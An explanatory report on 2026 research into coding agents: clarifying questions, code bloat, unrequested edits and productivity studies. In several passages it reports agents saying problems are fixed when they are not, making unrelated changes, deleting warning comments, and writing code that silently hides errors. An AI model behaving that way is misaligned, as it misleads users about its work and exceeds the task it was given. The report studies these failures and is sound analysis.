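An agent that always gives in scores 0%, and so does one that never changes its mind. A perfect agent scores 100%. The agent may still build what the user wants, since the decision belongs to the user. It is sycophantic only if it also says the problem has gone away.

Until someone publishes such results for coding agents, "a little too sycophantic" remains one experienced user's impression of the January 2026 models. His complaint about trade-offs, which these benchmarks don't measure, is also one user's impression.

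### Planning first, and the price of a question

Of the remedies Karpathy had tried by January, only plan mode had helped. A plan for MenuGen would probably have included a line about matching payments by email, and spotting the mistake there takes seconds, much less time than finding it in the finished code. But the plan helps only if the reader knows that people can have more than one email address and thinks of it at that moment.

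*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this way of working. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent is told to clear up everything critical by first questioning a simulated client, with no limit on how long this takes. It then builds the software without further help and passes only if the result meets every acceptance test.

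| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions first closed about 62% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's results on incomplete and complete requests ((49 − 6) / (75 − 6)). Among the nine models the researchers tested this way, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%.

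The gap remains partly because agents don't ask about everything and sometimes misunderstand the answers. Depending on the model, agents were wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Some needs also emerge late. In the real Upwork conversations, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange.

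Agents also plan badly if they haven't looked at the project first. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description for their database queries, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to the database. An agent should therefore read the project before it proposes a plan, and it should still be able to ask questions after it starts work. Karpathy's wish for a "lightweight inline plan mode" is consistent with this.

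Every question takes up the user's time, however. It is worth asking when:

chance of a wrong guess × time to repair it > time the question takes

If an interruption takes up three minutes of the programmer's time and a wrong payment design would take five hours to repair, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. If a wrong button label takes two minutes to change, the agent should always guess. The agents in UnderSpecBench took little account of possible damage, and an agent like that will ask too often about labels or too rarely about payments.

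Agents' questions also limit how many agents one person can direct. If an agent works for 20 minutes on each task and a programmer spends four minutes on it, she can keep (20 + 4) / 4 = 6 agents busy. If each agent also asks two questions per task, and each takes her three minutes to answer, she spends ten minutes per task and can keep only (20 + 10) / 10 = 3 agents busy.

People may also stop reading what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests are surely harmless, but someone who has just approved a dozen is likely to approve the next one too, and may approve a forty-item plan without reading all of it.

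In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, which reduces the delay. An agent working on MenuGen, for example, could have built the page that displays the dishes while Karpathy decided how to identify his customers.

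## Do agents still write bloated code and make unrelated changes?

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still write far more code than the job needs. In his January notes, Karpathy complained that agents overcomplicate code and the interfaces between its parts, and leave behind code the program no longer uses. In his example, the agent cut a 1,000-line program to 100 lines as soon as he suggested a simpler way. He also said agents sometimes changed or removed comments and code unrelated to the task.

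### Twenty-one lines or two

Suppose the web shop charges 5 euros for every delivery, and the owner wants free delivery for orders of 50 euros or more. An agent might write this:

```python
class DeliveryRule:
    def cost(self):
        raise NotImplementedError

class FreeDelivery(DeliveryRule):
    def cost(self):
        return 0

class FlatDelivery(DeliveryRule):
    def __init__(self, fee=5):
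        self.fee = fee

    def cost(self):
        return self.fee

def choose_rule(total, threshold=50):
    if total is None:
        return FlatDelivery()
    if total >= threshold:
        return FreeDelivery()
    return FlatDelivery()

def delivery_cost(total):
    return choose_rule(total).cost()

def delivery_cost_old(total):
    return 5
```

The shop needs only this:

```python
def delivery_cost(total):
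    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

Both versions pass a test with orders of 30, 50 and 80 euros. The long one includes code to support delivery rules that nobody has requested, and it keeps the old function under a new name although nothing calls it. If a fault elsewhere leaves an order without a total, the short version stops with an error, while the long one charges 5 euros and hides the fault.

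In the same file, the agent might also delete a comment warning that the warehouse's software rejects prices with more than two decimal places. Comments don't run, so deleting one can't make a test fail, but the next person to edit the rounding code won't see the warning.

### What laboratories can reward

Karpathy's explanation for such code starts from what a model can practise. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, he argued that the best predictor of where AI will do well is whether a computer can verify the result. To practise a task, a model must be able to restart it, attempt it many times efficiently, and get an automatic reward.

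At the Sequoia event in April 2026, Karpathy added that AI labs also have to care about the task. For example, GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and he thought this had a lot to do with someone at OpenAI deciding to add chess games to the training data, though some people attributed it to general progress.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, both versions of the delivery code earn a reward of 1, because both pass the tests. A trainer could subtract a little for length:

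reward = 1 − 0.01 × number of lines

The long version would then earn 0.79 and the short one 0.98. But this formula would also reward an agent for deleting a necessary precaution that no test covers. It would even reward squeezing five clear lines into one obscure line, because it measures length and not clarity, which is harder to measure.

Karpathy suspects that training doesn't reward the aesthetics of code, or doesn't reward them well enough. He sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this, and he suggested that a panel of language models could judge writing, which is also hard to verify. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, uses a program to check whether the agent completed the task, then a judge to look through the agent's commands and changes for precautions it didn't need.

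### "It works, but it is gross"

In the same talk, Karpathy said that agents' code can be "bloated, copy-pasted, awkwardly abstracted, brittle". He calls it "very bloaty" in the less edited transcript that Dubach quotes.

His example was microGPT, which he had published in February. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and generates text with it, without any libraries. The file includes its own code for calculating gradients. He called it the result of a decade-long obsession with reducing language models to their essentials, and wrote, "I cannot simplify this any further."

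He told the Sequoia audience that he had kept asking a model to simplify the code further, but it couldn't. He said it felt like "pulling teeth", and concluded that reinforcement learning hadn't trained the model for this task.

This is a very demanding test that few programmers could have passed either. It also doesn't contradict his story of the 1,000 lines. An agent can remove obvious waste once somebody suggests a simpler design, but making a compact program even smaller may require finding a design that nobody has suggested.

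Karpathy also said in the talk that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent, but he was talking about December, when he was vibe coding. His complaints are about what he sees when he does read the code.

### Adding features to the same program

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and then discard its code, so the agent never has to build on its own clumsy work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems that expand in stages, 196 in total. At each stage the agent receives new requirements and the program it wrote at the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

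In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text, and later has to extend it to handle JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, make automatic corrections, and support three more languages. An agent whose first version assumed Python everywhere has a lot to rewrite.

The researchers measured two kinds of bloat. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in complicated functions. To calculate it, they count the independent paths through each function. A function with no decisions has one path, and each `if` adds another.

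weight of a function = paths × √lines

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / weight of all functions

Suppose the shop's checkout function has 16 paths and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 160. Two smaller functions each have 4 paths and 25 lines, which gives each a weight of 20. Erosion is then 160 / 200 = 80%. It rises if the agent puts every new delivery rule into the checkout function, which is often the quickest way to get a feature working.

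Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Code by | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 76% |
| All 15 models, average | 44% | 68% |
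| Open-source repositories, average | 19% | 34% |

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' projects and 53% of the repositories. Duplication almost doubled between the first and last stages, while the other wasteful patterns barely increased. This fits Karpathy's complaint about copying and pasting. In one of Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared helper.

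The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents. The researchers based some of their 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen from agents, and they told the agents only to solve the problem and didn't ask for tidy code. But hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about as well as major frameworks, so fame doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI's models wrote tidier code with each release in the table, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. So better models don't automatically write less bloated code, and Karpathy may well be right that what each lab trains for matters. All these models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, so the table doesn't show how the best current agents would do.

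Agents also struggled with long projects on the benchmark. The best performer, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar benchmark, now called *SWE-Milestone* (2026), in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own code. Bloat may have contributed to these failures, but so did ordinary bugs, because a mistake at an early stage can cause test failures at every later one.

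### How much of a change the task needed

Unrelated edits are harder to count than duplicated lines, but one approach is to compare the size of an agent's patch (its complete set of changes) with that of the project developers' own fix. *Refine After Generation* (2026) examined 28 AI systems on SWE-bench and found that every one changed more lines than the developers had, with the median system changing 122% more.

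However, patch size is a poor measure of unnecessary changes. A long patch may contain useful tests, and size comparisons vary between benchmarks. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that Claude Opus wrote larger patches than the developers did on one set of tasks and smaller ones on another.

A more careful study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026), examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Most of the patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

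1. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. They undid one block and left the rest of the patch in place.
3. They ran the task's tests again. If a test failed, the patch needed that block. If everything still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.
4. They restored the block and repeated the test with the next one.

They also did this with the developers' own fixes. In the delivery example, the change that added `delivery_cost_old` would count as unneeded because undoing it wouldn't break any tests.

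On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra changes were to tests and documentation. Outside the test files, agents changed only 9% more lines. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' fixes. On DeepSWE, the figures were 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

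By this measure agents do no worse than people, but tests miss a lot of necessary behaviour. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, in which a language model writes small programs to compare how the code behaves with and without each block. This check reverses the result, with agents 4.5 percentage points worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified. But it favours developers, because it counts a block as needed if it has the same effect as the developers' fix. Neither comparison is quite fair, but both suggest current agents and developers are fairly close on small repairs.

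In the same study, about 18% of the agents' blocks of code lay outside every function the developers had touched, and 62% of those blocks were unneeded. When the researchers tested unneeded code in more detail, 89% of it changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error, as the long delivery function does.

Experiments that agents forgot to clean up accounted for only 4% of the unneeded code. Agents wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself. The method examines only what the agent changed, so it can't detect the kind of dead code Karpathy complained about if that code was there before, such as an old function the agent should have deleted.

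Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of their SWE-bench tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Both results fit Karpathy's view that training a model to pass tests doesn't teach it to write short code.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes how an unrequested change can ruin a good fix. The task was to add one option to Astropy, a Python astronomy library. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. In a second attempt, one AI reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and another failed to reject the question as irrelevant. The agent then added that function and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests.

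There is less evidence on what happens to agents' code after they submit it. Goel and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. They also cite studies of public pull requests by Peralta and colleagues and by Pham and Ghaleb as evidence that agents' contributions often need a reviewer's help or later rework. Maintainers can refuse a patch for many reasons, so these results don't measure bloat on its own.

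### Asking the agent to clean up

Karpathy cut 900 lines with one question, but he had already noticed the problem. Goel and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need a person to notice it first. They asked each model to justify every change in its finished patch and drop whatever it couldn't justify. By the stricter check, this removed 36% of the unneeded code. But about a third of what the models dropped was needed, and 1.8% of the patches stopped working.

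The researchers also tried deleting every block of code that could be removed without making the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. An automatic reward for short code could similarly teach agents to leave out code that is needed.

### The file named after Karpathy

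Many programmers try to prevent bloat with standing instructions instead. The best-known set is andrej-karpathy-skills, an unofficial 65-line file based on Karpathy's January complaints. According to Agentpedia, its repository had 226,645 stars on GitHub by 30 October 2026.

The file has four rules. The first requires the agent to state its assumptions, ask when it is unsure and object when there is a simpler approach. The second, "Simplicity First", forbids features nobody requested, abstractions for code used only once, and error handling for impossible situations. If the agent writes 200 lines that could be 50, it should rewrite them. The third, "Surgical Changes", requires the agent to change only what it must and leave neighbouring code, comments and formatting alone. Under the fourth, the agent turns the request into success criteria it can check, as Karpathy had recommended.

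In the delivery example, the second rule forbids the three classes and the third protects the warehouse comment. The file's stars show that people like it, but they aren't evidence that it works. Karpathy had already written that a few simple attempts of this kind hadn't fixed the problems, and Agentpedia calls the file "a mitigation, not a cure".

Tests of instruction files in general have mostly measured whether the files help agents complete more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Across all the paper's tests, instruction files raised costs by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of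 attempts without a file and 56% with one, while Codex fell from 59% to 57%.

Gloaguen and colleagues still found that agents followed the instructions in the files well. One file in Khatri's experiment included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. An instruction to keep code simple could therefore make code tidier even if it doesn't help the agent pass more tests.

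Orlanski and colleagues came closest to testing that when they repeated SlopCodeBench with an "anti-slop" prompt. The prompt lists kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid, much like the second rule of the Karpathy file.

| Model | Prompt | Stages with every test passed | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 31% | 42% |
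| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 21% | 21% |

The anti-slop prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ended up with less erosion than the average open-source repository, although their code was still more verbose. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last, while code from GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 kept getting worse as features accumulated. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer stages with the prompt, perhaps because it left out precautions that the hidden tests required. This drop may be overstated, since the researchers compared against each model's best standard run. A prompt that made agents write a plan first reduced bloat less than the anti-slop prompt did.

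Other studies suggest that the wording matters. *Refine After Generation* found that systems explicitly told to make minimal changes wrote patches as large as systems that weren't. But it compared different systems, so it is weaker evidence than a test of one model with and without the instruction. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), agents with any of three kinds of instruction file, even a generic one, made more code changes than agents without one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, got better results by targeting three specific habits, such as repeating a test when the code hasn't changed. Their short, hand-written rules cut costs by 8% to 42%, while rules that models wrote from their own past work cut them by at most 22%.

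Agents follow instructions more often when automated checks enforce them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks that run outside the model. Agents complied with 67% of the rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88% when the checks enforced them. The web shop's programmer could add such a check to reject any function that nothing calls or that has more than 10 paths. It would catch `delivery_cost_old` but not the three unnecessary classes, because the program uses all of them and each is simple.

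## Do programmers get more done with agents?

Karpathy thought agents were worth using despite their bloated code. In January he felt much faster, but he thought the larger effect was that he did things he would not otherwise have attempted, which he called an expansion.

Researchers can measure speed by timing people on a fixed list of tasks with and without AI. This method misses expansion, where programmers take on tasks they otherwise wouldn't have, because the list is set in advance. Counting finished work can detect expansion, but it may give a trivial program the same weight as an important one.

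### Slower in early 2025, while feeling faster

The best-known timed experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

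Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

These developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The models were also several generations older than those Karpathy was using in December. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to doubt anyone, including Karpathy, who only feels faster.

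### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the result. Both trials measured the same quantity:

change in time = average time with AI / average time without AI − 1

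METR calls a result such as −18% a "speedup". The minus sign means that tasks took less time.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If AI cuts task time by 18%, a task that takes 100 minutes without it takes 82, so the developer works about 1.22 times as fast. But both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

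The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half of their tasks without it. METR (2026) had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

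Suppose the web shop's programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. An agent saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, which she would hate to do by hand. If she submits all ten, the trial should measure an average saving of 27%. If she holds back those four, it should measure 5%.

Developers who did submit such tasks didn't always finish them, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its figures probably understate the benefit of AI. It thought developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

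*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and people. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases with the largest gains in the data, the estimated saving rose to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the missing tasks may have been unlike anything in the data, as the developer with the 20-hour tasks suggests.

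METR's November 2026 pilot avoids this problem by comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so nobody has to work without AI. That also means it can't show how much faster either group was than people working by hand.

### Three times the speed, but at most twice the value

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three other questions about the value of their work, such as how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

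In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR explains the difference between speed and value. People with AI take on different tasks, so the answer depends on which tasks one counts. Suppose the web shop's programmer works 40 hours a week and can build two kinds of thing:

| | Hours by hand | Hours with an agent | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 10 | 8 | 10 points |
| Dashboard | 10 | 1 | 2 points |

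Without an agent, she builds four features, worth 40 points. She builds no dashboards, because each would take as long as a feature and be worth a fifth as much. With an agent, she builds four features in 32 hours and eight dashboards in the remaining eight hours, for a total of 56 points.

- On the features she used to build, she is 10 / 8 = 1.25 times as fast.
- The week's twelve jobs would have taken her 120 hours by hand, so on her new list she is 120 / 40 = 3 times as fast.
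- The value of her work has risen to 56 / 40 = 1.4 times what it was.

All three figures are correct. The dashboards are an expansion in Karpathy's sense, and because of them, someone can honestly report a threefold speedup while the shop gains much less. They also leave the shop slightly better off than the figure for features alone suggests.

The survey answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which studied different people, was finding a slowdown at that time.

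Amy Deng of METR (2026) had a language model judge, from the records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions, how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven METR employees who had run the sessions. The estimate includes jobs like the dashboards, so METR's *Notes* treat it as an upper limit, as Epoch AI did with its Codex estimate.

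### When coding is 30% of the job

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's work. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code take about 25% to 35% of the time spent on developing software. The rest goes on working out what to build, reviewing, debugging, meetings and documentation. If coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same:

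speed of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.06) ≈ 1.32 times faster. Even if code appeared instantly, the other 70% would remain, so the job could become at most 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times faster.

But the time spent on the other work may change too. If code review accounts for 20 percentage points of the 70%, and reviews take 50% longer because there is more code to read, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.86 of the old time, and the speedup falls to 1.16 times. If agents instead make all the other work 1.5 times faster, for example by finding bugs and drafting documentation, the whole job becomes about 1.9 times faster.

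This limit matters less for new personal projects, because coding takes up more of the time. If coding takes 80% of the time, doing it five times faster makes the whole project about 2.8 times faster, and the most that faster coding can achieve is a fivefold speedup. The formula doesn't apply to a project that nobody would have started without an agent, because there is no earlier time to compare with. Much of what Karpathy built in 2026 was of this kind, so he could have gained a great deal from agents even if they saved a large company little time.

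### More code than finished software

Studies of companies can show whether gains in coding reach the finished product, but they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two coding agents that run in the terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and counted the pull requests they merged. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who used either agent in the second week of January with a forecast based on colleagues who never used them. Over almost four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than forecast (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was about 29% in February and 20% in March and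 April, but chance could explain the difference. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

Everyone at Microsoft already had autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their editor, so the 24% is the gain from adding the newer agents. The engineers who used them had chosen to, however, and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that the same engineer merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more. But people may use agents more in weeks when they have many small jobs. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that counting pull requests rewards people for making small ones.

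At the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests after their firm adopted agents. But they did not resolve significantly more issues, meaning pieces of work that had reached users, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether firms were finishing fewer but larger pieces of work, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and they found no sign that issues had grown. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

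Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These were the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own:

| What they counted | Compared with before |
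|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step where a person has to decide, check or combine something. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human work is 0.25. This number measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. For a single stage that depends equally on both, the standard formula gives:

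output = (0.5 × *c*⁻³ + 0.5 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code, *h* is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the code grows fivefold, output rises by just under 26%, and no amount of further code would raise the gain above 26%. Someone in this position would gain more from help with reviewing than from a faster agent.

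More software doesn't necessarily mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in three of four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. Some may be poor, and others may need more time to find an audience. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer describes developers doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Demirer expects better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks.

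The largest gains may be inside the AI companies. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that agents have more than doubled what individual researchers there get done. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 (2026)* might have settled the question because METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

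### Unfamiliar languages and extra projects

Karpathy valued agents partly because they let him work on code he didn't know how to write. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) looked for this effect among 5,346 GitHub developers. In the month of their first commit with Claude Code, developers used about 2.5 more programming languages than their earlier monthly average of 0.9, which includes months when they published no code. About 1.2 of the languages were new to them, judging by their recorded history.

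Some of this increase could come from Claude's own commits, but about two-thirds of it remained when Quispe and Xu left those commits out. They claim only that the developers published code in new languages, not that the developers learned them. They also can't be sure that Claude caused the change. Someone who has already decided to write a program in Rust may install Claude Code to help, so the new language and the new agent appear in the same month.

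Microsoft engineers described a similar change in a survey. One said an agent made it possible to take on "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Such work may be very useful to a team without producing anything customers notice.

A randomized trial has also tested expansion, though with researchers and not professional programmers. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted a coding agent. After six months, they had started 14% more data-analysis projects than a control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. They also used AI more for cleaning data (34% against 25%) and for checking whether their results held up under other assumptions (39% against 28%).

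Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and the control group could also start using agents, which would have narrowed the difference. The extra projects may still lead to papers. The result supports Karpathy's claim that people with agents attempt more, but so far gives no evidence that they complete more. It is also more credible because it isn't especially favorable to the company that published it.

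All of these measures would miss much of what Karpathy made for himself. His camera dashboard has one user, isn't in any app store and didn't need a release. If it was useful to him, he did gain from it, but only he can judge how much.

### Do the best programmers gain the most?

Karpathy also guessed that agents would widen the gap between the best engineer and the average one. Unequal gains would widen it only if the engineers who were already ahead gained the most.

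In TFD's reanalysis of the METR trial, AI saved the average developer 7% of their time, and the developer who benefited most saved 25%. Suppose that developer had already been twice as fast as the average:

new gap = 2 × (1 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.25) = 2.48

If that developer had instead started at half the average speed, they would have risen to 0.62 of the average, and the leader's advantage would have stayed about the same. TFD doesn't report which developers were the fastest to begin with, so the reanalysis shows that gains vary but not whether faster or slower developers gain more. With only about 14 tasks per developer, even the 25% is a rough estimate.

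Other studies mostly suggest that less active or less experienced programmers gain more. Demirer and colleagues found larger increases in coding among less active developers. At Microsoft, junior engineers gained more from agents than mid-level ones, but so did senior managers. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming did better, but everyone using the agent did well.

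These results may not extend to harder work. A small game leaves an expert little room to do better than a novice, and a count of commits doesn't show who chose the right thing to build. There are some signs in Karpathy's favour. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a trial at Google that year, that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%. Developers who spent more of their day on code were faster with it. Quispe and Xu cite an economic model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that only assists people helps the least knowledgeable most, while AI that works on its own helps the most knowledgeable. One of METR's seven employees may have saved several times as much time as another, even if all of the estimates are too high.

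So far, agents seem more likely to have narrowed than widened the gap in how much code people produce. Karpathy may still be right about the very best programmers, since people who rely heavily on agents were among those most likely to stay out of METR's trial.

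## Do programmers who delegate lose the ability to write code?

By January, Karpathy had noticed that he was "slowly starting to atrophy" his ability to write code by hand, as he wrote in a passage that *LLM Coding Notes* reproduces. This didn't seem to alarm him. He argued that writing and reading code are different abilities, which he called generation and discrimination, so programmers can still review code that they would struggle to write. Writing requires recalling many small details of syntax that a reader only has to recognize.

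Suppose the web shop's programmer wants to list orders from largest to smallest. In Python, she can write:

```python
sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.total, reverse=True)
```

If she has forgotten whether the last argument is called `reverse` or `descending`, she can't write this line from memory, but she can still read it. If the shop stores its totals as text, though, Python compares them one character at a time and puts a 90-euro order ahead of a 100-euro one, because 9 comes after 1. The line still looks correct. She will catch the mistake only if she knows how Python sorts text and thinks of it while reading.

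Delegation could therefore harm her in three ways. She could forget the word `reverse`, which an agent or a manual can supply in seconds. She may never learn how text sorts if agents have always written her sorting code. Or she may know how text sorts but stop noticing sorting mistakes after a year of skimming agents' code. Karpathy's argument answers only the first of these concerns well.

Karpathy has stressed the importance of understanding at other times. In October 2025 he told Patel that building something from scratch was "the only way to go" for anyone who wanted to understand it. In April 2026 he told the Sequoia audience, "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." According to Dubach, he added that information "still has to make it into my brain" and that he felt he was becoming a bottleneck.

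In the written version of the talk, Karpathy hopes to gain some of that understanding from wikis that a model compiles from his reading. In October he had told people to skip blog posts and slides and build the code instead. If that advice was right, reading a wiki will leave gaps in his understanding that he doesn't notice.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

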